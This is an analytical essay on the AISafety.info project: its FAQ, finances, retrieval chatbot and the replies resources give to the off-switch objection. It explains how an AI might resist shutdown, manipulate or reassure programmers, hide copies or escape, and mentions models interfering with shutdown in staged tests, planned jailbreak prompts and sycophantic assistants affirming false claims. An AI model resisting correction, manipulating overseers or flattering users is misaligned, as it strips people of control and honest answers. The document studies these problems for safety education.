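Siao (2023), in *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon*, told readers that relative newcomers could contribute meaningfully without much technical knowledge. People who have just learned something often remember what confused them, which helps them explain it, but they are also more likely to repeat a mistake that everyone around them believes. The team seems to have been aware of this risk. When it asked the forums for feedback that autumn, it listed factual and logical errors first and offered to arrange calls with experts who would review the entries on their own subjects.

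### The soft launch

That request was part of AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, from October 2023. The site then had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. The team wanted readers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to find problems before Miles told his much larger YouTube audience about the site. It listed six things it wanted to know, in rough order of priority. Missing questions came last, evidently because the team had enough after three years of collecting them.

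One reader, who was not an AI expert, began with the section for people new to AI safety and thought it would mean almost nothing to someone new to AI. The introduction described AI systems as growing "increasingly capable", and the reader asked, "Capable of what?" It then mentioned superhuman skill without explaining how a system might acquire it, followed by human extinction, at which point the reader expected a beginner to give up. One of Muehlhauser's early readers had made much the same complaint about his FAQ twelve years earlier.

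The team agreed that it could add some text and links, but explained that a short overview for everybody will either leave gaps in the argument, run too long or cover too little. The same reader disliked the dotted underlines that marked a definition every time a term such as AGI appeared, and suggested defining each term only once. The team saw the point but worried that people who missed the first instance would not realise a definition existed.

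Another reader liked the content but found the interface "very counterintuitive". The design was supposed to spare people from opening dozens of browser tabs, but closing an answer did not close the questions that had opened beneath it. The page grew more cluttered with every click, and it was impossible to tell which question had led to which. This made the reader less inclined to work through a whole topic. The team admitted that the behaviour was confusing and said it already planned to change it. A third reader asked for the page to scroll so that a newly opened answer was fully in view, and a team member jokingly called this the worst remaining problem with the interface.

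Volunteers had built the front end, and the post appealed for somebody to take charge of the redesign.

### The money

AISafety.info's funding application from the same period, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, gives the fullest account of the project's finances. The project had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and about $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for fellowships. Ten people working full-time for three months would have cost $75,000, so most of the $100,000 probably went to writers. Lightspeed Grants had offered another $75,000 for a further fellowship, but had not accepted a larger application to pay software developers.

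The applicants named Miles as quality control manager and Steven Kaas as leader of the writers. They hoped to hire developers and a chief executive if they raised enough money. They said the project might never become good enough for a full launch. They also said it might do harm, for example by convincing people that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to align, which could make them want to build it sooner.

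The next public information about AISafety.info's finances is much bleaker. *Keep Stampy Alive*, its appeal on a donation site, begins "Stampy is about to die." The project normally spent about $12,000 a month but had cut that to $6,000 by running with a skeleton crew. The team asked for $40,000, enough for three or four months at the normal rate. The appeal is undated, but it was online by February 2026, when it had raised $375. By May it had raised $395, enough to fund the skeleton crew for about two days.

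Small donations had never been the project's main income, so the total shows that the appeal failed, but not that the project ran out of money. A larger funder may have stepped in without any announcement. The team had committed to finishing a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that MIRI would be happy with. With more money, it wanted to make more videos, translate articles and run outreach events, and its list ended with "And, of course, write more articles." The written answers had been the reason for the project, but they were no longer its main fundraising priority.

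### The site in 2026

The site was still running on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* stored a copy of its home page. Two statements had replaced the tree of expanding questions at the top: that smarter-than-human AI may come soon, and that it could lead to human extinction. Links to an explanation and more arguments followed, four of them worded as claims, such as "AI may pursue goals" and "Experts are highly concerned". The chatbot, which uses a human-written answer when the site has one, was further down, along with sections for advanced readers. The team was also asking visitors to complete a three-minute survey to help set its priorities.

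The new page addressed the complaints about clutter and suited newcomers to the argument. Much like MIRI's *The Problem*, it presented a few claims in a fixed order. But it included no "why not just…" questions, so a visitor with a single objection had to ask the chatbot or keep clicking.

It is harder to find out who maintains the answers. The home page names Miles as founder, credits a "global team of specialists and volunteers" and says the site is a project of Ashgro, a US charity. In their working document for the scope statement, the editors planned a separate article on who writes the site, who funds it and how it began. In March 2026 the "About us" link still led to the scope statement, which covers none of this.

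Miles's Discord server remains the most visible place where the work happens. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a 2026 directory, rates the server "very active" and lists the site's content among its topics. That doesn't mean people are revising entries, though, and the published entries carry no dates of writing or last revision, which matters when claims go out of date. For example, the draft about starting early says that most interpretability work (research into what happens inside a model) uses toy models much less capable than current systems. That was fair in 2023, but in 2024 Anthropic applied one of the methods the draft cites to a commercial model. A reader who found such a sentence on the site would have no way to tell how old it was, and it is unclear whether the skeleton crew was still correcting entries by late 2026.

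## Can a chatbot answer the questions nobody has written up?

AISafety.info's writers could answer the common questions one at a time, but they would never reach the ones only a handful of visitors ask. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* (2024), a review by somebody on the project, reports that a visitor in Iowa asked the site's chatbot whether anyone had considered "maximizing non-zero sum-ness" as an alignment principle. Roughly, this means that an AI should look for outcomes in which everybody gains. An editor with hundreds of unfinished drafts has little reason to write that entry. In its 2023 funding application, AISafety.info called such questions the "long tail" and planned to handle them with an "automated distiller", a chatbot that searches the alignment literature and summarises what it finds.

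### The bad alignment bingo

Part of the push for a chatbot came from outside the project. In *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, ArthurB (2023) described a wave of people who were just learning about the risks from AI and seemed to be going through all the usual bad ideas. He offered $5,000 for the best conversational agent built for them by the end of March.

ArthurB thought that these people would never read all of Arbital but might read a long FAQ, and that a chatbot would be better still. He proposed indexing LessWrong, Arbital, the Alignment Forum and some good papers, then connecting the index to ChatGPT. He would instruct ChatGPT to list searches that would turn up relevant material, write an answer that reflects "the content and opinion of the data", and have infinite patience.

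The chatbot's patience would be an advantage, since people tire of exchanges like the one Yudkowsky scripted in 2001. The instruction about opinion is more questionable because it tells the chatbot to take the forum's side. ArthurB expected to need "jailbreak" prompts, which get a model to ignore parts of its training, because he thought ChatGPT had learned to play down the danger.

One reader said they would much rather have an FAQ, and expected carefully curated answers to beat even a fairly good chatbot. Another gave GPT-4 three documents through a commercial chatbot builder and found it poor at refuting bad ideas. That reader thought that three documents were too few and that a newcomer needs somebody to turn the summaries into an argument.

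ArthurB gave the prize to a member, laserfiche, for what he called the best and only submission, though other people posted links to at least four more in the same thread. Stampy's team entered an early prototype. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* (Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, 2023) describes a chatbot that three McGill University students entered. Stampy's team later built on their work.

### How Stampy's chatbot finds an answer

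Stampy's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method that first searches a set of documents and then has a language model answer from the passages found. AISafety.info explained the details when it announced a prototype in December 2023, and AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* gives a later, shorter version. Together they describe these steps:

1. A visitor types a question. If the site has a human-written answer to it, the chatbot shows that answer.
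2. If not, the software searches its collection of documents, which it has already split into passages of a fixed size. In AlignmentSearch, each passage was about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 words.
3. The search compares vectors, which are lists of numbers. A separate model has turned each passage into a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and it now does the same to the question.
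4. The software picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
5. It gives those passages to a language model, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite the sources. The model writes a summary, and the site shows it with links.

The prototype did not have the first step, so the language model always wrote the opening reply, and human-written answers appeared underneath as suggested follow-up questions. The later order is better for recurring objections because a reviewer has already checked what the visitor reads.

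To compare two vectors, the software multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. For a question q and a passage p, the score is

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

and a higher score means a closer match. The setup instructions in StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* call for vectors of 1,536 numbers, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose somebody asks, "Could we pay an AI to tell us what it is planning?" and the question's vector is (0.60, 0.80). Suppose also that the collection has only three passages. All the vectors here are invented.

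| What the passage is about | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a model a numerical reward for honest answers during training | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Whether an AI with its own goals would keep a bargain with people | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| Why companies pay bonuses to managers | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |

The passage on training scores highest, at 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96, because "reward" and "honest" are close in meaning to "pay" and "tell us". But it doesn't address the visitor's question. The visitor wants to offer the AI something it values in return for the truth, whereas a training reward is a number that developers use to adjust the model.

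If the software retrieves the two best-matching passages, a capable model can ignore the one on training and answer from the one on bargains. If it retrieves only the best match, the one on training, the model may tell the visitor that developers already pay AIs to be honest, and add a working link to a paper on a different subject.

The search also always returns something unless somebody sets a minimum score. If nobody in the collection had discussed bargains with an AI, the software would still return the passage on training. This is more likely with rarer questions. The method therefore works best for questions that have no entry but that somebody has discussed somewhere, perhaps halfway through a long forum post.

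Two other features were meant to help newcomers. Visitors could choose among three difficulty levels, which gave the model the same passages but different instructions. The site also attached one-sentence, human-written definitions to common jargon in the generated answers.

### The documents behind the answers

The collection is older than the chatbot. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) assembled it in *Understanding AI alignment research* because alignment researchers publish in papers, forum posts, blogs and talks, which makes the field hard for newcomers to navigate. They listed about 41,600 documents, including about two-thirds from LessWrong, 223 from Arbital and 132 from Stampy's own answers.

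Kirchner and colleagues collected the general LessWrong posts only as a baseline to compare alignment research with. But Lemoine and colleagues made all of LessWrong searchable in AlignmentSearch, because they found that a passage on another subject was occasionally just what was needed to answer a question. Turning the whole collection into vectors cost them about $50.

Kirchner and colleagues selected another 4,621 papers using a program trained to tell known alignment papers from other AI papers they cite. Given one of each, the program ranked the alignment paper higher about three times in four, so some of the papers it selected are probably only loosely about alignment.

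Stampy's volunteers later cut the collection down. The version on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, has 14,271 documents and includes only selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One of their scripts removes forum posts without the right topic tags. Posts also need a minimum karma score, according to a comment under Abram Demski's *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024).

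Lemoine and colleagues had already dropped LessWrong posts with negative karma to keep the chatbot from "parroting back foolishness". But karma comes from forum members' votes, so this kind of filter can also remove a sensible post that annoyed them.

The volunteers warn on Hugging Face that the LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". They are warning people who train models on the data, but the problem matters at least as much for a chatbot that answers from it. A newcomer who asks whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe will get an answer built mostly from the writing of people who think it might. AISafety.info's editors have promised to represent all the major positions among safety researchers, and they can do that in entries they write themselves, but the search returns whatever text is closest to the question.

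The collection may also be getting old. In 2023, AISafety.info said that automatic updates would always give the chatbot newer information. But in a 2026 comment under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a maintainer of the dataset said that the Hugging Face copy was out of date, that the code needed work, and that they themselves were "the main bottleneck". The chatbot's database could be newer than the public copy.

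The same person said that the code does not collect comments. That is a serious gap for recurring objections, because some of the best replies, as with Muehlhauser's FAQ, are in the comments.

### How good are the answers?

AISafety.info tells visitors that its chatbot, Stampy, will sometimes make things up, and that they can check the sources when in doubt. This works only if visitors open the links and the linked pages are about the claims. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reported that half of the responses from early AI search engines, which also answer questions with links, lacked supporting citations, and that a quarter of the citations given were irrelevant. Those systems are long out of date, but this was the right kind of test, and AISafety.info does not seem to have published one for Stampy.

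Early judgements of AlignmentSearch were impressions. Lemoine and colleagues thought it did at least as well as GPT-4 and Bing. A reader who tried it for a few minutes found it had trouble with basic questions. Asked why people think AI is an existential risk, it mentioned superintelligence and humans being turned into paper clips, without explaining why a machine would do that. The students agreed that this was sometimes a problem and expected to fix it quickly. Much of the collection is by and for people who already know the argument, so the search may have trouble finding passages that explain it from the beginning.

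The closest thing to a quality test of Stampy is a review of every recorded visit involving the chatbot from early June to early August 2024. Most of the early visits were developers testing it, and few outsiders asked sincere questions. Somebody in São Paulo asked why a superintelligence so eager to meet its objective would not simply change the objective, and a game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice on moving into AI safety. The reviewer thought the replies to the sincere questions were all satisfactory, although a visitor from Iowa had to rephrase their question a few times. This is weak evidence because one person connected to the project judged a few conversations by no stated standard.

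The failures in the recordings are more informative, because several happened on the questions newcomers are most likely to ask. One visitor asked whether AI will kill everyone and got an error message. Another asked why people assume future AI will be much smarter than humans, waited several minutes and got nothing. A third typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and received a generated answer, although the site had a human-written one. Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. The reviewer attributed most of the strange output to a single bug in how the software summarised the conversation so far, and had found a fix.

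The team also asked people to report bad answers. Its form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, has separate boxes for the question, the answer and the citations, the information needed to check whether a link supports a claim. But readers can only report errors they notice, and newcomers are unlikely to notice a wrong claim about alignment. Some people typed their complaints into the chatbot instead. A team member said on LessWrong that the logs kept these messages, but there was no way to pick them out automatically.

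The AISafety.info team had committed to finishing a chatbot that MIRI would be happy with, but neither organisation appears to have explained what that would take. The team hoped that further donations would make the chatbot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", meaning a tool that helps people reason well, so they evidently did not think it was one yet. MIRI's staff could judge whether the chatbot gets MIRI's arguments right. But MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field, and a chatbot could satisfy it while misrepresenting Robin Hanson or Paul Christiano, so Hanson and Christiano would have to read the answers too.

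### Have general assistants made it redundant?

One participant in the bounty thread predicted in 2023 that GPT-4 with a large enough context window (room for a long text in the prompt) would beat any custom chatbot. Stampy runs on general models, so in a sense it never competed with them. It used GPT-3.5 in early 2024 and Anthropic's Claude by that summer. Stampy adds its choice of documents and human-written answers. General assistants can now search the web and link to what they find, including AISafety.info's own pages, so the choice of documents matters less than it did. A reader of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether other tools had superseded the chatbot, and nobody from the team replied there.

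The 2026 post about having Claude read the literature shows how much a general model can help a newcomer, in this case a former quantitative trader who had spent about a month learning AI safety. Claude found roughly 350 papers, and the former trader then gathered about 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Claude read and summarised the ones it confidently classed as AI safety, producing a searchable database of close to 4,000 papers. Because the method follows citations, it under-represents blog posts, which are a large part of Stampy's collection. Few people with a passing doubt about AI risk would build such a database, but they can ask the same model their question in a minute.

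For a rare question, a general assistant is probably the better choice in 2026, because it can reason about a proposal that no document in Stampy's collection discusses. Stampy's remaining advantage is on common questions, where it can give an answer that a person wrote and a reviewer approved, although AISafety.info built it mainly for rare ones.

When Demski, an alignment researcher, asked a general assistant (Claude or GPT-4) for papers on a very niche topic, it usually invented the references, and he often could not tell until he searched for them. He was mostly using versions older than Claude 3, and an assistant that searches first is less likely to cite a paper that does not exist. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were fake when the questions concerned science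 with a broad consensus. Alignment has no such consensus, so the rate may be higher for alignment questions.

An assistant that agrees too readily is a bigger problem for somebody with a "why not just…" idea. Demski complained that Claude and GPT-4 would enthusiastically agree with whatever he said and summarise his own points back to him. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a news item from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes a study which found that models can recognise a claim as false and still affirm it, and even elaborate on it, when a user keeps nudging. The newest version of a model was not always the most resistant.

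The other person in Yudkowsky's script does this kind of nudging. Yudkowsky never gave way, but an assistant might, and the newcomer would leave believing an expert system had approved the idea. The danger may be greater with alignment proposals than with plain facts, because few proposals are simply false and it is easy to write "that could work with some refinements" about any of them.

Developers can reduce the tendency. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods against ten measurable alignment failures. They class sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an alignment failure. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved general ability. But this was an experiment, and it does not show how readily today's assistants agree with newcomers.

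Readers can't argue a human-written entry into changing its answer, but the entry can't ask what they meant. Someone who types "why not just give it rules?" might be doubting the danger or proposing a remedy, and a chatbot could ask which. But chatbots sometimes answer too soon. Demski's brother once told Bing that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and Bing replied with sensible but generic advice before he had explained his quite specific idea. Demski compared this to a nervous intern who rushes off to write a report.

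Some chatbots are built to argue for one side, which at least makes them less likely to give in. MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, presented one meant to convince people that AI could kill everyone. After a message, it asks how helpful it was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, and one of the zeros came from somebody who was already convinced. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post pointed out that even a 10 out of 10 does not mean the person has been persuaded or will act differently.

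## What do these resources say to "why not just turn it off?"

Each of the main resources has a human-written reply to the off-switch objection: section 5.1 of Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, Yudkowsky's Arbital page, Robert Miles's Computerphile video, and an entry by AISafety.info's volunteers. All four give the same reason a machine might resist being turned off, but only Miles explains to a newcomer why that reason is so hard to remove.

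### The four replies

Alexander asks whether people could turn off or reprogram his pi-calculating machine once they noticed it trying to take over the world. He answers "No," because the machine produces no digits when it is off and will therefore work hard to stay on. He then adds Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence. The passage is about 280 words long and suits somebody who has just read section 4, where Alexander explains how people could end up with a machine whose only goal is to produce digits.

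Alexander's "No" is stronger than his argument supports. A machine with a reason to stay on can still fail to do so, and he admits that a safely contained superintelligence could do little to resist. His answer therefore relies on his earlier argument that containment is hard.

*Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is about 240 words long, and only one sentence addresses why a machine would resist being turned off. It says that even the goal of bringing somebody coffee implies avoiding shutdown. The rest describes what designers should aim for. When somebody presses the shutdown button, an advanced AI should suspend itself safely to disk, and it should not object to the button or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Designers would need to write a goal that really means "shut down" and find a way to swap it for the AI's normal goal. Yudkowsky words the shutdown goal to exclude an AI that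 leaves a hidden copy of itself running, or one that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure the original stays off. In a harder version, the AI would also repair a broken switch. The page suits readers who already accept the danger and want to know what researchers are trying to build.

Miles (2017), in *AI "stop button" problem*, tells a story in which every fix causes new trouble. It goes roughly as follows, according to Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a machine-written summary of the video:

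1. A robot has the goal of fetching a cup of tea, and a baby is in its way. When its owner reaches for the stop button, the robot fights back, because it can't fetch tea once it has stopped.
2. The owner makes the button worth exactly as much to the robot as the tea. The robot presses the button itself, since that is quicker than making tea.
3. The owner moves the button out of the robot's reach. The robot now has a reason to manipulate the owner. If it wants to avoid shutdown, it acts safely around the baby until the owner trusts it. Miles compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests.
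4. The owner keeps the button secret. A generally intelligent robot learns enough about people to guess that it exists, and hides the fact that it has guessed.
5. The owner patches each failure as it appears. This works only if somebody can foresee every failure.

The video lasts 20 minutes, according to the TheTVDB entry *AI "Stop Button" Problem* (2020). That is long for someone with only a passing doubt, but the video is the best of the four for someone who keeps thinking of fixes, because Miles proposes the fixes himself. When the researcher Ram Rachum asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had made a demo of the coffee problem, someone recommended the video, which had about a million views by then. The person thought it seemed to "click with laypeople".

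AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off if it starts to misbehave?* compares an AI to a person, who also has an off switch in the sense that somebody can kill them. A parent who placed no value on their own life but loved their child would still fight off a killer, because a dead parent can't protect anybody. An AI with a goal would have the same kind of reason to avoid shutdown. The entry is about 275 words long, plus footnotes that mention escaping through the internet, making copies and hiding intentions as ways an AI could resist.

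This is the best reply for somebody with two minutes. The parent needs no survival instinct, so the comparison also answers LeCun's objection about instincts. The editors listed other phrasings in the entry's Google Doc, including "Could we program an AI to automatically shut down?" But somebody who asks that may be thinking of a timer, which the entry doesn't discuss and for which the editors have a separate question.

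### The argument they share

All four replies depend on roughly the same steps:

1. The AI has a goal that it has not finished pursuing.
2. It understands that it will make no more progress after shutdown.
3. It can do something to make shutdown less likely, such as disabling the switch, copying itself or talking people out of pressing it.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit of doing so.

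This is an example of instrumental convergence because the first two steps apply to nearly any goal. The coffee example shows this more clearly than the pi example. Alexander's machine has the goal of computing as many digits of pi as it can, so a reader may think the problem comes from asking for too much. The coffee robot has a small job with a clear end, and it still can't do it if it is off.

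The incentive also grows with the chance that the switch will be used. If the coffee robot thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody will switch it off, disabling the switch improves its chance of delivering the coffee by at most a thousandth. Almost any downside, including the risk of alarming its owner, would outweigh that gain. But the incentive is largest when people have noticed something wrong and are about to use the switch.

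Step 4 is the most open to doubt. A machine that cared about obeying people as well as about coffee might let them stop it, and most newcomers will suggest something like this next. The difficulty is deciding how much it should care about obeying.

### What should shutdown be worth to the machine?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, give the main formal treatment in the MIRI paper *Corrigibility* (2015). They studied a shutdown button because shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and an AI that resists it will presumably resist subtler kinds. They did not expect anybody to attach a literal button to a superintelligence.

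In their model, the AI acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It follows a normal goal if nobody presses and a shutdown goal if somebody does. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that meets five conditions:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any helpers or successors it builds also obey the button.
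- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The AI chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score, so the designers must decide how many points to award for shutting down. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. With a little effort, which would lower the value of its work to 9 points, the AI could either reassure the programmers and cut that chance to 10%, or provoke them and raise it to 90%.

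| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them | Provoke them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The AI does best by reassuring the programmers when shutdown is worth 0 points, for an expected score of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and by provoking them when shutdown is worth 20. It leaves them alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points.

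The range is this wide only if manipulation substantially lowers the value of the AI's work. If it lowers that value by only 0.1 points, the range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. A cleverer AI would probably lose less value by manipulating, so designers would have to set the payment most precisely for the systems they have most reason to worry about.

Making an AI value shutdown too much could be worse than making it value shutdown too little. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that can't reach its own shutdown button might do deliberate harm to convince its programmers to press it.

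Viewers of Miles's video argued over this point in a Boing Boing forum thread, *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*. One was disappointed because the designs seemed oversimplified, and thought a few exceptions in the code would fix them. Another replied that the tea stands for a much more complex goal, and that the robot will crush the baby if the button is worth even fractionally less than the goal. "Fractionally" is too strong, since the table shows that the button can be worth somewhat less without the robot resisting if resistance carries a penalty, but the reply is right that exceptions don't remove the problem.

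Some philosophers have accepted one side of the dilemma. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. If the AI learned to escape human control and gained access to its own off button, it would press the button before doing harm. The worry is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, which the paper treats as less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

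### Utility indifference

Designers could instead try to keep the two payoffs equal automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happened, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

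Soares and colleagues worked out a version for the shutdown button. If U_N is the score on the normal goal and U_S the score on the shutdown goal, the AI receives U_N when nobody presses. When somebody does press, it receives U_S plus a correction, f, which depends on the AI's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

E means the expected value, or probability-weighted average. Suppose the AI expects 30 points from its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and 2 points for a proper shutdown if somebody does. The correction is then 28, so the AI expects 30 points either way. If it expects only 5 points from its work, the correction falls to 3. After a press, the AI still prefers a proper shutdown to a botched one, because the correction adds the same amount to both.

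Soares and colleagues proved that this AI would not give up anything, however small, merely to change the chance that someone presses the button. They also found that the AI behaves as if nobody will ever press it, which causes two problems.

One problem is that the AI has no reason to make its helpers stop safely. For example, if it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, but only with some extra work. It won't do even a minute of that work, because the machines' behaviour after a press doesn't affect its total. If the machines would cause a terrible accident after a press, U_S falls, but the correction rises to compensate.

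The other problem is a kind of wishful thinking. Suppose the AI's normal goal gives it 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. In a more serious setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed.

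Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the expected score might fix the coin problem, but they expected the machinery problem to be harder. They also noted that "shut down" can mean different things. An AI that is halfway through constructing a building could drop everything immediately, which might hurt people nearby, or it could keep part of itself running for days to take the building apart.

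The problem remained open. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even at a cost. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a LessWrong post, explains why without formal notation, using an AI that makes tea. We want the AI to spend effort replacing bad tea with good tea, but none on replacing either tea with shutdown, or shutdown with either tea. If the AI scores every outcome on a single scale, shutdown must then score the same as both bad tea and good tea. The two teas therefore score the same as each other, and the AI has no reason to make good tea rather than bad.

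Thornley's proposed solution is an AI with gaps in its preferences, which would not trade tea for shutdown or shutdown for tea, even though it does not rate them as equal. The post describes a loophole. Suppose that, without interference from the AI, the programmers would press the button half the time and the tea would be bad as often as good. The AI could cause a press in the cases where the tea would be bad, and prevent one in an equal number of cases where it would be good. The chance of a press would still be half and all the tea would be good, but the programmers would no longer decide when the machine stops. Thornley replied that his design rules this out, because resisting shutdown uses resources and his AI would reject any plan that did worse for each possible shutdown time. The post's author was optimistic but not yet convinced.

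### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Stuart Russell and his colleagues gave a robot the goal of benefiting a person without telling it exactly what that involves. AISafety.info's editors list the paper as further reading for their entry.

The robot has a plan whose value to the human is u, which the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, for an expected value of E[u]. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the plan when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(u, 0)].

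Waiting is never worse than the other two options. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average of u, and at least 0:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot wants the switch to work because it learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good. It would have no reason to want a lightning strike to switch it off at random, because it would learn nothing about the plan from that.

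Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice one time in five. The human allows a good plan 80% of the time and a bad plan 20%, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The robot should still wait. But if the robot is certain the plan is worth +10, waiting is worth 8 and acting is worth 10.

| | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot unsure, human always right | −2 | 0 | 6 |
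| Robot unsure, human wrong one time in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Robot certain of +10, human wrong one time in five | 10 | 0 | 8 |

With these payoffs, the robot does better by ignoring the human and acting once it is more than about 89% confident that the plan is good. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But ignoring the human is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong.

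Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In their model, the robot can learn about u only from the human's decision. They point out that if it had another way to learn, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The original result relied on convenient assumptions about beliefs and human mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of either, but the result still depends on human judgement.

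MIRI's researchers had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, built by programmers who assume they can correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The AI would be uncertain in one sense, since it would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging everybody, because its mistake is in how it decides what is good for people, and pressing the switch wouldn't change that.

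The disagreement is over whether designers can give the AI the right thing to be uncertain about. The off-switch game assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human and that the human's decision is good evidence of what benefits them. If designers could guarantee both, they would already have solved a large part of alignment. The game is therefore a better argument for aiming for this design than for trusting any particular off switch.

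Miles took up this approach five months later in a second 20-minute video, *Stop Button Solution?*, which TheTVDB's *Stop Button Solution?* (2020) dates to August 2017. He explains cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In this framework, an AI tries to learn a person's goals by watching and asking. According to Summify, he also warns that an AI that becomes overconfident about what people want might override the button.

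### Limits, chatbots and new evidence

| Reply | Explains why rewarding shutdown can backfire | Mentions the limits of deferring to people | Says today's models may accept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, section 5.1 | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's Arbital page | States the requirement without explaining it | No | No |
| Miles's video | Yes | In the follow-up | No |
| AISafety.info's entry | No | No | In a footnote |

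A 275-word answer can reasonably leave out the coin and the toddler. But the short replies would be better with one sentence saying that a reward for shutting down can give the machine a reason to cause its own shutdown. Many newcomers will think of a reward as soon as they understand why the machine would resist, and AISafety.info tells them only that nobody knows how to make a goal-directed AI corrigible even in simple cases.

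AISafety.info discusses today's models only in a footnote, but the point deserves more space. Most people who ask the question in 2026 have used a chatbot that stopped when they told it to. The footnote concedes that one could argue some modern language models are corrigible, and explains that the hard part is making a powerful, goal-directed AI corrigible. Readers who skip it get the parent and child example but no explanation of why their own experience seems to contradict it.

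None of the four replies includes evidence from 2025 or 2026 models. In staged tests, some of these models have interfered with their own shutdown or tried to avoid replacement, although in ordinary use they generally stop when people tell them to. Alexander's section 5.1 has no editor's note. Yudkowsky last updated his page in February 2017, and LessWrong's copy of *Shutdown problem* has the same text. Miles's videos predate the models. AISafety.info's entry is the easiest to revise, but it has no test results.

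In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, a Future of Life Institute article, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) combines the old argument with newer evidence. She begins with a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to escape when it believed it faced shutdown, and immediately adds that this happened in a small percentage of cases and only after testers had strongly prompted the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Then she explains Russell's coffee robot. The evidence makes the coffee robot seem less fanciful, and the argument gives a reason to expect more such cases. But the article is two years old, and readers may wonder whether newer models do the same.

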